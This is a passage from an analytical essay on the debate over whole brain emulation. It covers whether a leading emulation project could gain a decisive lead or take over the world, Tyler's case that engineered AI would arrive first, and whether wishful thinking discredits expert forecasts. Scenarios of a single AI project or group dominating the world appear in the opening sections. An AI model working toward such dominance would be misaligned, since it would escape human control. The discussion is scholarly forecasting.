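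Shulman's doubts about repayment and expropriation also apply to the leader's borrowing. He noted that a firm on the way to an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, its creditors could no longer force it to pay and would have to rely on its honour. This is a reason to expect a secretive leader to depend on its own earnings or on a state. Miller's open capital market therefore fits the period before emulations become cheap better than the period after.

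How long a leader can keep its design secret depends on its staff. Shulman observed that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with Communism, but had more success keeping them from the Nazis. He thought a project that copied a few people chosen for their loyalty could avoid that weakness. His later paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson doubted that early copies would be so cooperative, and human evidence cannot settle the matter because no employer has ever had a workforce of copies of one person. The thousands of humans who built the first emulation would also know a good deal about the design, and the project could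 not go back and select them for loyalty.

Even with secrecy, a lead may not last. Suppose a rival reaches the leader's starting point a year late, with the same hardware, and p is 0.5. The leader is then 51 times as efficient as the rival. A year later it is about twice as efficient, and a year after that, one and a half times. If p is 1, the ratio stays constant, and if p is above 1, it widens until one of them reaches a limit. A leader facing diminishing returns would have to use its advantage quickly, by stopping the rival or buying up the hardware it needs. Shulman's prediction of a lasting lead depends on either such action or high returns.

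Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between three technological landscapes in his comments on "Total Tech Wars". On a smooth landscape, nobody takes over even if the competitors share nothing. On a somewhat steep one, a leader dominates if everyone keeps secrets, but not if they share. On one with cliffs, one participant may be able to take over even after sharing everything it had. Fear of a takeover can cause one only on the somewhat steep landscape. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology on that landscape and AI on the one with cliffs. Hanson replied that he had yet to see an argument for the cliffs, and there was none in Yudkowsky's classification.

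Whether a short lead matters depends on the hardware. Yudkowsky imagined a state with emulated researchers only one day ahead of its rivals. In the example with a million researchers, one day of work raises efficiency by 14% at p = 0.5, 32% at p = 1 and 90% at p = 2, which is hardly enough to take over the world. But Yudkowsky assumed that advanced nanotechnology already existed, so the emulations could raise their own speed to 100,000 times the human rate within an hour. His scenario depends mostly on the nanotechnology, which supplies hardware far beyond anything the project could have rented.

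A leader might also use its advantage for something other than making emulations cheaper. Shulman asked Hanson whether someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, and then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human, would fail to build a superhuman AI by hand within a month. The copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work in that month. They could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds operate. Hanson had said his own experience in AI led him to expect such problems to be very hard, though he allowed that a vastly richer society might solve them. That is a lot of work, but nobody knows how many researcher-years the problem requires.

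Econlib, in a note on the debate's release as a free e-book, sided with Hanson if superintelligence is possible at all, and expected it to come gradually and from many places. Hanson allowed an exception in "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that if scanning and brain modelling matured well before computers became cheap, emulations would displace workers gradually as costs fell. But if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when running an emulation already cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit". That group would start with a large e₀ and plenty of affordable hardware, the conditions Shulman's argument requires.

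## Tyler's view: engineered minds would come first

Hanson and Shulman disagreed about what the first cheap emulations would do, but both described a world with no other machine intelligence. Tim Tyler thought that world would never exist, because he expected engineers to build better minds by other means long before anyone could emulate a brain. Those minds would take the jobs Hanson expected emulations to do, leaving emulated workers with almost no economic value. Any takeoff would then come from another technology.

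In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler disputed the claim that scanning someone's brain and running it as software will probably produce intelligent machines before any other approach does. He did not object to researchers looking to the brain for clues. But he thought the brain was a poor component, cobbled together by random mutation and natural selection, and that duplicating it in another material would take an enormous effort.

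Supporters of emulation answer that its timetable is at least easier to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists this as an advantage, since researchers can measure scanning resolution and simulation speed, while the benchmarks for AI are ambiguous. Tyler granted that nobody knew how long engineered AI would take, but thought it would be much simpler than emulation. Predictability also doesn't determine which will come first, because a project that will certainly take sixty years may finish after one that could take anything from ten to a hundred.

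### Birds and aircraft

Engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds. They knew from nature that flight was possible, but they did not get the details of their designs from it. Tyler pointed out that the same is true of many other inventions. Nobody designed a water filter by scanning a kidney, or the Hoover Dam by scanning the work of beavers, and solar panels are not much like leaves. In later online comments, he allowed that people do scan things when they want a copy, as with photographs and sound recordings. He thought few would want a copy of a human worker, because human workers are already cheap.

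The online essay *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers studied birds. They helped to develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built gliders from what they learned. Tyler accepted this kind of borrowing, but insulin is harder for him to explain. Drug companies make it by putting a copy of the human gene into microbes, which then produce exactly the same molecule as the human body. So engineers do copy organisms when they can and have no better design of their own. The dispute is about whether that will be true of minds, so the analogy creates only a presumption in favor of Tyler's view.

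Flight also turned out to follow principles that fit into a few equations, and intelligence may have no such principles. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model for designing* (2020), researchers want a theory of intelligence that holds in both tissue and silicon, but have found "a muddle of details". Without such a theory, copying the brain looks more attractive. But the same article says researchers don't understand why AI models work as well as they do. Developers built useful systems by training them, without anything like a theory of lift. Emulation is therefore not the only way to get a working mind without understanding it.

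In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo defends the analogy against people who conclude from the brain's complexity that AI must be hard to build. He argues that evolution usually produces complicated, efficient designs, even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well. The brain would therefore look complicated whether AI is hard or easy to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evolution had a 99% chance of producing a complicated brain if AI is hard to build and a 95% chance if it is easy. Observing that the brain is complicated then multiplies the odds that AI is hard by only 1.04.

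This answers an objection to Tyler without showing that AI is easy. But the two routes differ, because someone designing a mind may find a way around the brain's complexity, while someone copying a brain has to reproduce whatever part of that complexity matters.

The analogy is also limited because an aircraft carries passengers better than a bird but can't feed itself, land on a twig or produce more aircraft. Tyler's examples make it likely that designed machines will beat brains at particular tasks, but they give much less reason to think that any one machine will do everything a person can. He may not need the stronger conclusion, because each occupation that engineered AI takes over leaves less work for emulations, and Hanson's investors were counting on the wages from that work.

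### Where the complexity lies

Hanson had compared brain emulation to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer who wants to play an old game writes an emulator that imitates the old processor. The game then runs unchanged, and the programmer needn't know how it works. Tyler replied that this is worth doing only because the emulator is simple compared with the game.

He thought the proportions were different in a brain. Its large-scale structure mostly organises itself as its small components interact with one another and with their surroundings. So most of the complexity comes from the environment and the components, and a brain emulator would have to reproduce the components. A brain also has no natural boundary between the program and the machine that runs it.

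Tyler is right about the boundary between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that software depends only on the stored bits, so, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain, a computer emulator can ignore the electronics underneath. Nobody designed the brain that way, so researchers have to discover which details they can leave out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still treats as an open question whether a faithful emulation can model only neurons or must go down to individual molecules.

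His point about the environment is weaker. What people have learned from their surroundings is stored in their brains, largely in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. A good enough scan would copy all of it, just as the old game is copied. An emulator that worked for one brain should also work for any other properly scanned brain, so engineers would have to do the hard part only once.

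An emulation of an adult brain would already be educated, which is one attraction of the approach. Tyler answered that training is slow only for robots that must practise in the physical world, and that a system can learn quickly from the internet or a virtual world. He could have added that a trained AI is also a file, which its owner can copy as easily as an emulation. The economics of copying that Hanson and Shulman relied on therefore apply to both technologies and give emulation no advantage.

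Copying a brain may well require less understanding than designing a mind, as supporters can argue, but it could still require a lot. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that a map of the brain's structure, without recordings of its activity, leaves many of the model's settings undetermined. Its plan therefore begins with measurements of the living animal, before anyone cuts up the brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that researchers can emulate the brain without working out how it works.

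### Is the wiring enough?

In *Everything and More* (Journal of Philosophy, 2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum makes the most detailed case that copying a brain will be harder than it looks. He concludes that emulation is no more compelling than the other distant routes to superintelligence. His criticism focuses mainly on the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

A wiring map leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons behave. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, these chemicals act on every neuron and every synapse. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986, and Mandelbaum says they still have little idea what its connections do. In people, drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably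 without altering the wiring.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. The mind may depend on processes below the level of the neuron, in which case a copy would need far more data, and a molecule-by-molecule copy would be out of reach. Or consciousness may require the brain's biological material, in which case software could not be conscious. He takes this second, "biological" theory seriously, partly because of an experiment on vision, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

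Subjects who briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four can name only three or four of them. But if the experimenter points to a row afterwards, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. The philosopher Ned Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report. That is a problem for theories that equate being conscious with being available to the rest of the mind, which are the theories most favorable to emulation.

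Consciousness matters economically in this argument because Mandelbaum suspects that wanting something involves feeling something. An emulation without feelings might then have no motivation, and perhaps no beliefs. A billion copies wouldn't help with research if none of them wanted to do it, and their owners would have giant calculators they could neither understand nor control.

Hanson replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He noted that the paper never discusses the other routes to superintelligence, so it can't show how emulation compares with them. He agreed that nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious and that copying more detail would take longer, but said people in the field had long known both. In his experience, nearly everyone had expected that the wiring alone wouldn't be enough.

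He rejected the argument about motivation. By definition, an emulation responds to the same inputs with the same outputs as the person it copies, so an employer could select, train, instruct and reward it in the same way. Employers and armies don't know today whether their staff and soldiers have real motivations or convincing imitations.

A commenter who had studied under Mandelbaum objected that Hanson was attacking a straw man. Mandelbaum was describing a copy of the wiring alone, which he expected to behave differently from the original. His example was a "sickly sloth" copied from someone bursting with energy. The commenter still thought Mandelbaum's argument probably failed, but for other reasons.

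That is a fair reading of Mandelbaum, but it means his objection applies to far fewer emulations. Of the models that most experts at the 2007 workshop favoured, the simplest leave out the chemical influences he describes, but the more detailed ones include them. A lethargic copy of an energetic person would also fail Sandberg and Bostrom's test for emulating an individual, so its makers would know they had left something out. Mandelbaum gives good reasons to expect emulation to be slow and difficult, which supports Tyler's view, but much weaker reasons to think that an emulation that passed its tests would refuse to work.

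### Cheaper without being understood?

Even a working emulation would change little until engineers made it cheap. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky doubted that they could find the large savings Hanson expected without understanding the software well enough to write their own AI. He wrote that proposing to make a "whole-bird emulation" vastly more efficient without knowing how the bird works was a much stronger claim than proposing the emulation itself.

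If Yudkowsky is right, engineered AI would arrive before cheap emulations even if the first emulations came before it, because the knowledge needed to make emulated workers competitive would also make them unnecessary.

Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings relative to a first emulation that would probably be far too detailed, and he cited Sandberg and Bostrom in support. They expect early emulations to simulate more than later ones, because researchers won't yet know which elements they need. Engineers could, for example, replace the full chemistry of a synapse with a short rule for how it passes on signals and how its strength changes, run both versions, and keep the shorter one if the emulation behaves normally. They would need to know about synapses, but they wouldn't need a theory of how people reason.

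The same roadmap suggests where such savings would end. Simulating a brain in larger units takes much less computing power but requires far more understanding of how the brain works. Engineers may know enough about cell membranes to simplify them, but to replace a whole brain region with something that needs less computing power, they would have to know what the region does. So Hanson has a good answer for the early savings, but Yudkowsky's objection applies again once the surplus detail is gone. Neither of them estimated how much less computing power an emulation would need by then.

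The early work may also help the competition. AI developers would like to have a short rule for how synapses learn, and they could use it without scanning anyone. Tyler made a cruder version of this point in his comments. He wrote that if someone got a scanned fruit-fly brain working, someone else would enlarge it 10,000 times and hack it into something useful. Borrowing the learning rule is more plausible. A fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, so the enlarged brain would have about 1.4 billion, less than 2% of the human number, and nobody knows whether it would be good for anything.

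How serious this is depends on the kind of research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that connectome mapping may do more good than harm, since it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. But a project to build a working human emulation can't stop at mapping, because people learn on the job and their emulations would have to as well.

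### Who would buy an emulated worker?

Tyler also argued that emulation would give customers the wrong product. Machines have mostly made up for human weaknesses, because a machine that does what people already do well has to compete with them. He expected the first powerful machine intelligences to come from efforts to make up for those weaknesses too. The organisations best placed to pay for them, such as search companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency, typically want something enormous with superhuman abilities. A brain scan would give them the controller for a human body, which would then need a real or virtual body.

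This argument is convincing for early emulations, which would cost more than employees, but less so for cheap ones. Wages are the largest cost in a rich economy, so anything that did ordinary human work for much less would have more customers than a hedge fund's trading system. Buyers could also run emulations faster than people or in very large numbers, which would be a kind of superhuman ability. For cheap emulations, Tyler's argument therefore depends on his other premise, that engineered AI would already be doing the same work for less.

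Tyler expected engineered minds to come first partly because he thought the brain was inefficiently wired. He wrote that a telephone engineer would laugh at its design, because it joins its parts with point-to-point cables. A thousand telephones would need 499,500 lines to connect every pair directly, but only a thousand to connect each one to an exchange. The comparison is loose, since each neuron doesn't connect to every other neuron, and in an emulation the cables would become entries in a database. But the computer would still have to keep track of them all, including those that serve digestion or balance, which someone designing an artificial accountant could leave out.

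Tyler also wrote that nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot that hopes to move to Australia and become a television star. An emulation would keep human ambitions and a human temper, and might have a claim to human rights. He expected people to deny such machines the vote and equal treatment under the law. Hanson thought legal status would matter less than cost. In a passage added to his 2008 post, he argued that the wealth on offer would create a huge black market unless governments everywhere enforced a ban with draconian measures. That is plausible if emulations are the cheapest workers available, but few people would break the law to employ one if an engineered system could do the same work without human ambitions.

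### Who would pay for the years before it works?

Tyler's last economic argument is that an engineered AI can earn money while it is still far from human ability, because even a slightly better search engine is a better product. A half-finished emulation of a person, however, can't do half the person's job. Tyler said emulation doesn't work and so has no applications, which makes it hard to fund, and he suspected that some of the existing interest in it was for publicity.

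He overstated this. Sandberg and Bostrom think that even a complete list of the brain's parts would be immensely useful to researchers, as genomics has been to cell biology. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that accurate models would let scientists run some experiments on a computer before trying them in living subjects, which could save resources in mental health research. Governments also fund science that has no product. The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023, though an expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) listed its EBRAINS branch among past projects that fell short of their goals.

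But money for partial results won't necessarily lead to a whole emulation. A laboratory that studies depression may need a good model of a few circuits and have no use for an emulation of a whole person. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of applications for partial results also includes pattern recognition and AI, so some of the income would come from work that advances AI, the main alternative to emulation.

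A large enough prize could make up for the lack of intermediate products, as Hanson's story supposes. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, a billion-dollar attempt with a 1% chance of success has an expected return of $100 billion. But suppose that engineered AI has a 90% chance of taking the market first, and that copycats leave the winner with a tenth of the value. The expected return falls to $1 billion, which only covers the cost, and investors would still have to wait years for it. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how Tyler's prediction could be partly self-fulfilling. Investors who expect engineered AI to win will fund it instead, and emulation will fall further behind.

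## What a charge of wishful thinking can and cannot show

Tyler thought the case for engineered AI was so strong that he had to explain why informed people rejected it. He attributed their rejection to wishful thinking, which means believing something is more probable because one wants it to be true. He made this charge in 2008, in the comments under Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", during an exchange about whether the subject deserved his time.

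### Seven reasons to take part

Tyler wrote that he wasn't inclined to explore what would follow if emulations came first. The idea seemed like a joke to him, and he doubted that many people took it seriously. Another commenter gave him seven reasons to engage with it anyway, and he answered each one.

| Reason to engage | Tyler's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. If emulation is likely by some date, that limits how long business as usual can last. | The limit is too loose to tell us much. |
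| 2. A path to emulation is also a path to AI that borrows from the brain. | Everyone knows such a path exists, and he did not plan to criticise that. |
| 3. Hanson, Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute have studied these scenarios carefully and take them seriously. | He gave this more weight, but suspected wishful thinking. |
| 4. Earlier work makes further contributions cheap. | "Why throw good money after bad"? |
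| 5. Results about emulation takeoffs suggest what to look for with engineered AI. | People can think about that more clearly without emulations. |
| 6. If he is right, he may persuade careful thinkers. | "Fame, glory and converts?" Maybe. |
| 7. Good criticism encourages academics to work on important questions. | A critique would have some value, but other things matter more. |

The third reason concerned expertise. Because these people were so knowledgeable and careful, the commenter thought it important to see how they could disagree with Tyler, and whether they had information he lacked. This reflects a common view that you should become less sure of your conclusion when someone as able and well informed as you disagrees, unless you can explain the difference.

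Tyler tried to explain it person by person. He could understand Sandberg, whom he saw as a brain scientist who wanted to get into the business of superintelligence. He found Hanson "a bit of a mystery" and thought he had perhaps formed his views long ago and got stuck. He didn't know much about Bostrom's views, and he noted that there were smart people on the other side too. He repeated his suspicion that the scenario was "a whole lot of wishful thinking" and added, "Everyone involved seems to want to save the human race!" He doubted that much of humanity would last, especially its brains, which he called obsolete junk.

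Most of that answer isn't about wishful thinking. A career interest or an opinion formed too early can make someone attached to a false belief without their hoping it is true. Other explanations involve no motive. In a later online discussion, one sceptic proposed that people expect emulation to arrive suddenly because it is so far away that they can't picture the gradual steps towards it.

Tyler also left unclear which belief he was explaining. A commenter under the same post suggested that Hanson's view was an outlier among futurists and computer scientists. Hanson replied that most of the brain researchers he had met seemed to think emulation feasible within a century, but that almost nobody besides him had detailed opinions about its social consequences. The broad expert support was therefore for feasibility, which Tyler accepted. Very few people had vouched for the rest of Hanson's scenario,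 so their reliability mattered more.

### How much an expert's word is worth

Tyler's suspicion is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is poorly supported because its cause has no connection with its truth. Its premises are that the people who study emulation want humanity to survive, and that this wish would lead them to expect emulation first whether or not the evidence favoured it. If both are true, their expectation gives an outsider little evidence that emulation will come first.

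A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose you give the emulation-first claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then an expert endorses it. Suppose also that such experts would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so you multiply the odds by this likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become even, which raises the probability to 50%.

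Now suppose that half the experts want the claim to be true so much that they would endorse it whether or not it is true, while the other half judge as before. An expert picked at random would then endorse a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, so the endorsement raises the probability only from 20% to 27%.

If every expert would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. Showing that an expert is unreliable removes the support their endorsement gave, but it isn't evidence against the claim. Lowering the probability below 20% requires a reason to expect emulation to be late, such as Tyler's points about funding and customers.

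Tyler's word "everyone" also matters, because counting endorsements is less useful when the endorsers share a wish. Three independent experts with a ratio of 4 each would raise the probability from 20% to 94%. If each has an even chance of being a wishful thinker, independently of the others, three endorsements raise it to 46%. But if the three share a culture, so that all or none of them are wishful thinkers, the second and third experts add almost nothing: the combined ratio is again 1.5 and the probability is 27%.

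Experts' motives matter much less when we judge their arguments. If a factory doubles both its machines and its workers, output doubles under Hanson's assumptions, whatever he hopes for. Shulman's claim that a larger hardware base turns slow progress into an explosion fails because his own equation implies otherwise. Asking what Shulman wanted would not have revealed this mistake, which a reader can find by rearranging the equation.

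Most arguments about the future fall in between, because they include estimates that readers have to take partly on trust. Hanson, for example, expected engineers to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily, and thought the leading project would be not much more than a year ahead. Someone who wants a particular conclusion may settle on convenient numbers or stop looking for objections too soon. Evidence of a strong motive is therefore a good reason to check the estimates and look for missing considerations, but it doesn't show what the correct estimates are.

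### Saving humanity, escaping death and attracting publicity

Tyler's charge in the comments was that people wanted to save humanity, while the physicist Richard Jones argues that they want to avoid their own deaths. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he says people believe uploading will be possible within our lifetimes partly because they take metaphors about the brain too literally, expect technology to advance too fast and confuse evolved systems with designed ones. But "above all" he blames wishful thinking that comes from an aversion to death and oblivion.

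Jones offers this explanation only after outlining a technical case. He expects researchers to map all the connections in a human brain, perhaps within decades, but only by slicing up a dead one. The map would not record the brain's electrical state or what its molecules were doing. Like Tyler, he points out that brains have no clean boundary between software and hardware. He argues that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things, so a true simulation would have to work at that scale, which is beyond any foreseeable computing power.

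He concludes with confidence that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but he is less sure that uploading will remain impossible forever. For that claim he argues, more speculatively, that random molecular motion in the brain may ultimately come from quantum fluctuations, which could make a person's behaviour unpredictable in principle. A reader replied that this sounded like an argument for choosing a suitable material for the copy rather than against copying. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard also weakens the point, since it requires only that a copy behave as the original might have.

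Jones rightly argues the science before turning to the psychology. If he is right about molecules, many people have made a mistake that fear of death may help to explain, but otherwise there may be no mistake to explain. Most experts at the 2007 workshop thought a less detailed model would be enough, and knowing which of them feared death wouldn't show whether they were right.

His charge also has a narrower target than Tyler's. Jones requires an upload to reproduce a particular person well enough for an outside observer to recognise them, whereas Hanson's employers need only a worker who does the job. Fear of death might lead someone to believe that uploading will arrive in time for them, but it gives them no obvious reason to think that emulation will come before engineered AI, since an engineered AI that cured ageing would serve them just as well.

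In *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, an advocate of life extension welcomes the roadmap in terms that fit Jones's description. The advocate imagines an era of advanced nanotechnology starting around 2030, with inroads into "the grail of radical life extension", and would like to have each neuron replaced by something more robust, but only slowly, one neuron at a time, to preserve the continuity of the self. Sandberg and Bostrom's procedure begins by cutting up a dead brain. Someone who wants to survive and doubts that a copy would be the same person has little reason to hope for this procedure.

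One commenter on Jones's post, who had four neurological disorders, was open about having a motive and wrote that people without these disorders would be "just as motivated" to believe in a reachable future if they had to live with the same problems. The commenter also argued that people had once called flying machines and chess computers impossible. That argument is weak, since many things that people called impossible have never happened, but the commenter's strong desire for a cure doesn't make it weaker. Jones replied that he wanted such advances too, and worried that distant dreams would draw money away from research that could help people now.

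The third charge in Tyler's essay is that emulation is "primarily a public relations exercise". He thought IBM wanted to repeat the publicity it had gained from Deep Blue, its chess computer. He called the futurist Ray Kurzweil a cheerleader for high technology. He could also imagine that people would rather hear that they would upload their personalities than that machines would take their jobs.

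Unlike wishful thinkers, publicists need not believe what they say. In this version of the charge, the wish is mainly the audience's, and the speaker profits from it. When Tyler repeated the charge on LessWrong, another participant agreed that people like Kurzweil might talk about merging with machines to make AI less frightening. But Kurzweil did not think emulation would come first. Hanson did, and the participant saw no sign that he was doing public relations. Tyler answered that he had mostly been thinking of IBM, and acknowledged that the company gave other reasons for its work.

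Given that concession, the charge is weak against Hanson or Shulman, though it may be stronger against research funding. Jones describes an "Economy of Promises", in which popular books and talks spread radical ideas and so influence what gets funded. Computational neuroscientists can benefit from talk of uploading without claiming that their work will lead to it. If he is right, a large budget for brain simulation is poor evidence that the researchers expect to emulate a person.

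### Does wanting something make it seem more likely?

The charges against sincere believers assume that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. Experimenters have had trouble confirming this, obvious as it sounds. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to produce a given colour. People who would gain from that colour gave no higher estimates than people who would lose. In other experiments, participants read about two contestants, such as parents fighting for custody of a child. Details that made one contestant more appealing didn't lead participants to think that contestant more likely to win. A slight effect appeared only when participants would themselves receive money if a particular contestant won.

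Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the wider literature in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). They found a clear effect in one old type of experiment, in which participants know how many cards in a pack are marked and must predict whether the next card will be marked. Participants predict a marked card more often when it would win them something than when it would lose them something. But the review found little solid evidence that desire raises the probabilities people state. In new experiments in 2010, Windschitl and colleagues also found that desire changed people's yes-or-no predictions but not their judgements of likelihood. A natural explanation is that when people have to guess, they guess the outcome they want.

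These experiments found that desire matters most when people answer yes-or-no questions about something very uncertain, such as "Will emulation come before engineered AI?" Much of the 2008 debate consisted of people taking sides. Asking forecasters to state a probability may therefore make them less likely to let a hope decide the answer.

More recent work gives Tyler and Jones better support. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,716 participants, who were less likely to correctly identify patterns that could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. The effect was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Paying people more for accuracy reduced the effect only when extra effort could make the evidence clearer. The effect disappeared when the patterns led to monetary gains instead.

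Fear of death, or of a hostile AI, is more like fear of a shock than hope of winning a small bet. The evidence about emulation is also ambiguous, and forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right. These conditions make wishful thinking more plausible here than the older experiments suggest. But Engelmann's participants made quick judgements alone, while Hanson published his reasoning and defended it against hostile readers. Public criticism may reduce the bias, although nobody has measured by how much.

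Researchers can test Jones's version of the charge. If fear of death drives the forecasts, people should tend to predict that the technology will arrive just in time to save them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly popularised this idea with a list of forecasts that seemed to support it. One critic pointed out that the list was badly inaccurate. It gave Bostrom's prediction as 2004, although he had spread his probabilities over the whole century and beyond. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was listed as predicting 2070, but he had also said that it might take anything from 5 to 500 years.

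Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran a better test in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines, and compared those dates with the forecasters' life expectancies. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, which counts against the idea that forecasters choose dates in the hope of being saved themselves. More than a third of the dates did fall about 15 to 25 years after the forecast, a range that would suit someone who wants attention but doesn't want to be proved wrong soon. These forecasts were about AI in general, however. Emulation appeals more directly to people who want to live on, so forecasts about it might give a different result.

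Surveys of the public show who likes the idea of uploading. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), found more approval among people familiar with science fiction, and more condemnation among those who are easily disgusted by sexual matters or value moral purity. In *Would You Exchange Your Soul for Immortality?* (2023), they report that earlier research also linked fear of death with moral approval, while religiosity may have the opposite effect. That is what Jones would expect, but whether people approve of uploading doesn't settle whether they expect it to happen. Someone could admire the idea and still think it impossible.

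### What the proponents wanted, and what they expected

The people Tyler accused have described their wishes. Researchers held a workshop after one of the Singularity Summits, a series of conferences on the future of machine intelligence. According to one report, every attendee said they wished emulation would arrive before artificial general intelligence. A participant remembered almost everyone hoping so, including Hanson, Yudkowsky and all the staff of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. The exceptions were people building general AI who were not working on making it safe. The person who gave the first report had the impression that the wish came mainly from fear of a hard takeoff, not from optimism about emulation itself.

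So Tyler was largely right about what these people wanted. But Hanson, Yudkowsky and the participant who described the workshop shared the wish and still made different forecasts, so something else must explain their disagreement. Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to machine intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations cheap without learning enough to write an AI, and Tyler later wrote that Yudkowsky seemed "less deluded" about emulation than the Future of Humanity Institute. The participant gave substantial probability to either technology coming first.

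This doesn't show that Hanson is free of wishful thinking, because the same wish could have raised everyone's estimate by different amounts or from different starting points. It does mean that the wish alone is a poor predictor of who will believe the emulation-first claim, and that some testimony deserves more weight than Tyler gave it. In the earlier example, a wishful expert always endorses the claim, so an expert who declines to endorse it isn't wishful. When someone who hopes that emulation will come first says that it probably won't, the listener has no reason to discount the statement for wishful thinking.

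Belief can also shape desire. The AI builders at the workshop hoped that engineered AI would come first, and they had presumably chosen their work because they thought it could succeed. Similarly, someone who already thinks emulation is feasible may begin to hope that it will solve other problems. An observer who finds both the hope and the belief can't tell from that alone which came first.

A person's account of how both changed over time is more informative, even though it comes from memory. Maximilian Schons, who has written a long report on brain emulation, gave one for Asimov Press in January 2026. When he began his research, he mainly wanted to limit the risks of advanced AI. He thought AI models might share human values more closely if people could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains into them. That is close to the motive Tyler suspected. But Schons also remembers finding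 emulation absurd in 2023, after he saw estimates that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars.

AI has since advanced so quickly that he is now "less certain" that emulation would make it safer, yet he has become more confident that emulation is possible. If his original wish had been driving that belief, one would expect the belief to have weakened as his hopes did. He cites faster ways to image neurons, tell them apart and check the tracing, which other researchers can test without knowing his motives.

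Schons has other reasons to hope. He expects emulations to help researchers study consciousness and mental illness, and he and his colleagues have spent more than 3,500 hours on the subject. He also finds it plausible that his readers will live to see the first human brain running on a computer, the kind of date that made Kelly suspicious. These are good reasons to check his estimates of cost and speed, but weak evidence that the estimates are wrong.

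### The sceptics have motives too

Anyone who discounts believers for having a stake in the answer must discount sceptics for the same reason. Developers of engineered AI gain money and prestige if investors expect their approach to win. Jones feared that computational neuroscience would receive too much money compared with research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, so he had a reason to welcome arguments against uploading. A reader under Hanson's post also questioned Tyler's motives, counting seven comments from him, half of them explaining why the topic wasn't worth discussing, and telling him that he "doth protest too much".

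The earlier arithmetic also applies when an expert rejects the claim. Suppose you think the emulation-first claim has an even chance of being true, and an unbiased expert rejects it. With the same error rates as before, the probability falls from 50% to 20%. If the expert instead comes from a group of sceptics, half of whom would have rejected the claim regardless, it falls only to 40%. One endorsement and one rejection from groups with equally strong motives cancel exactly, which leaves you with only the arguments to judge by.

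Motives are also easy to supply after the fact. Tyler suggested that Hanson might want to save humanity and that he had anchored on an early paper. Later he suggested that emulations appealed to Hanson because they kept economics and markets relevant. Any of these could be true, but a critic who can propose a new motive whenever the last one doesn't fit can explain away almost any belief, including a correct one.

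Tyler also accused the same circle of exaggerating danger. He called the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute doom-mongers, and argued that their funding often depended on how convincingly and dramatically they could portray doom. Another participant replied that the Future of Humanity Institute, in Oxford, was an academic department whose funding probably depended more on its academic work, and that academics tend to look down on doom-mongering.

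Tyler accuses these people of believing things because they are comforting and of promoting things because they are frightening. The two charges can be consistent, because people who are terrified of engineered AI have the most reason to hope for an alternative, and Engelmann's experiments suggest that anxiety encourages wishful thinking. But Tyler then has to show that the fear is exaggerated. If the fear is reasonable, wanting emulation to come first is a sensible preference, and he still needs evidence that this preference has distorted anyone's forecast.

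Tyler later wrote that Hanson's interest counted in favour of the emulation-first claim "because of who Robin Hanson is", but not by enough to overcome the claim's implausibility. If someone initially gives the claim a 1% chance, an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises that to just under 4%. If wishful thinking has cut the ratio to 1.5, the endorsement raises it to only 1.5%. Hanson's motives therefore hardly matter to anyone who starts that low, and the dispute is about whether that starting point is reasonable.

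## Do the scenarios promise to save humanity?

Tyler suspected that people believed in the emulation scenario because they wanted to save the human race. If he was right, the human race should do well in the scenario. Readers can check this without guessing at motives, because Hanson, Shulman and the others said what they expected to happen to humans and emulations.

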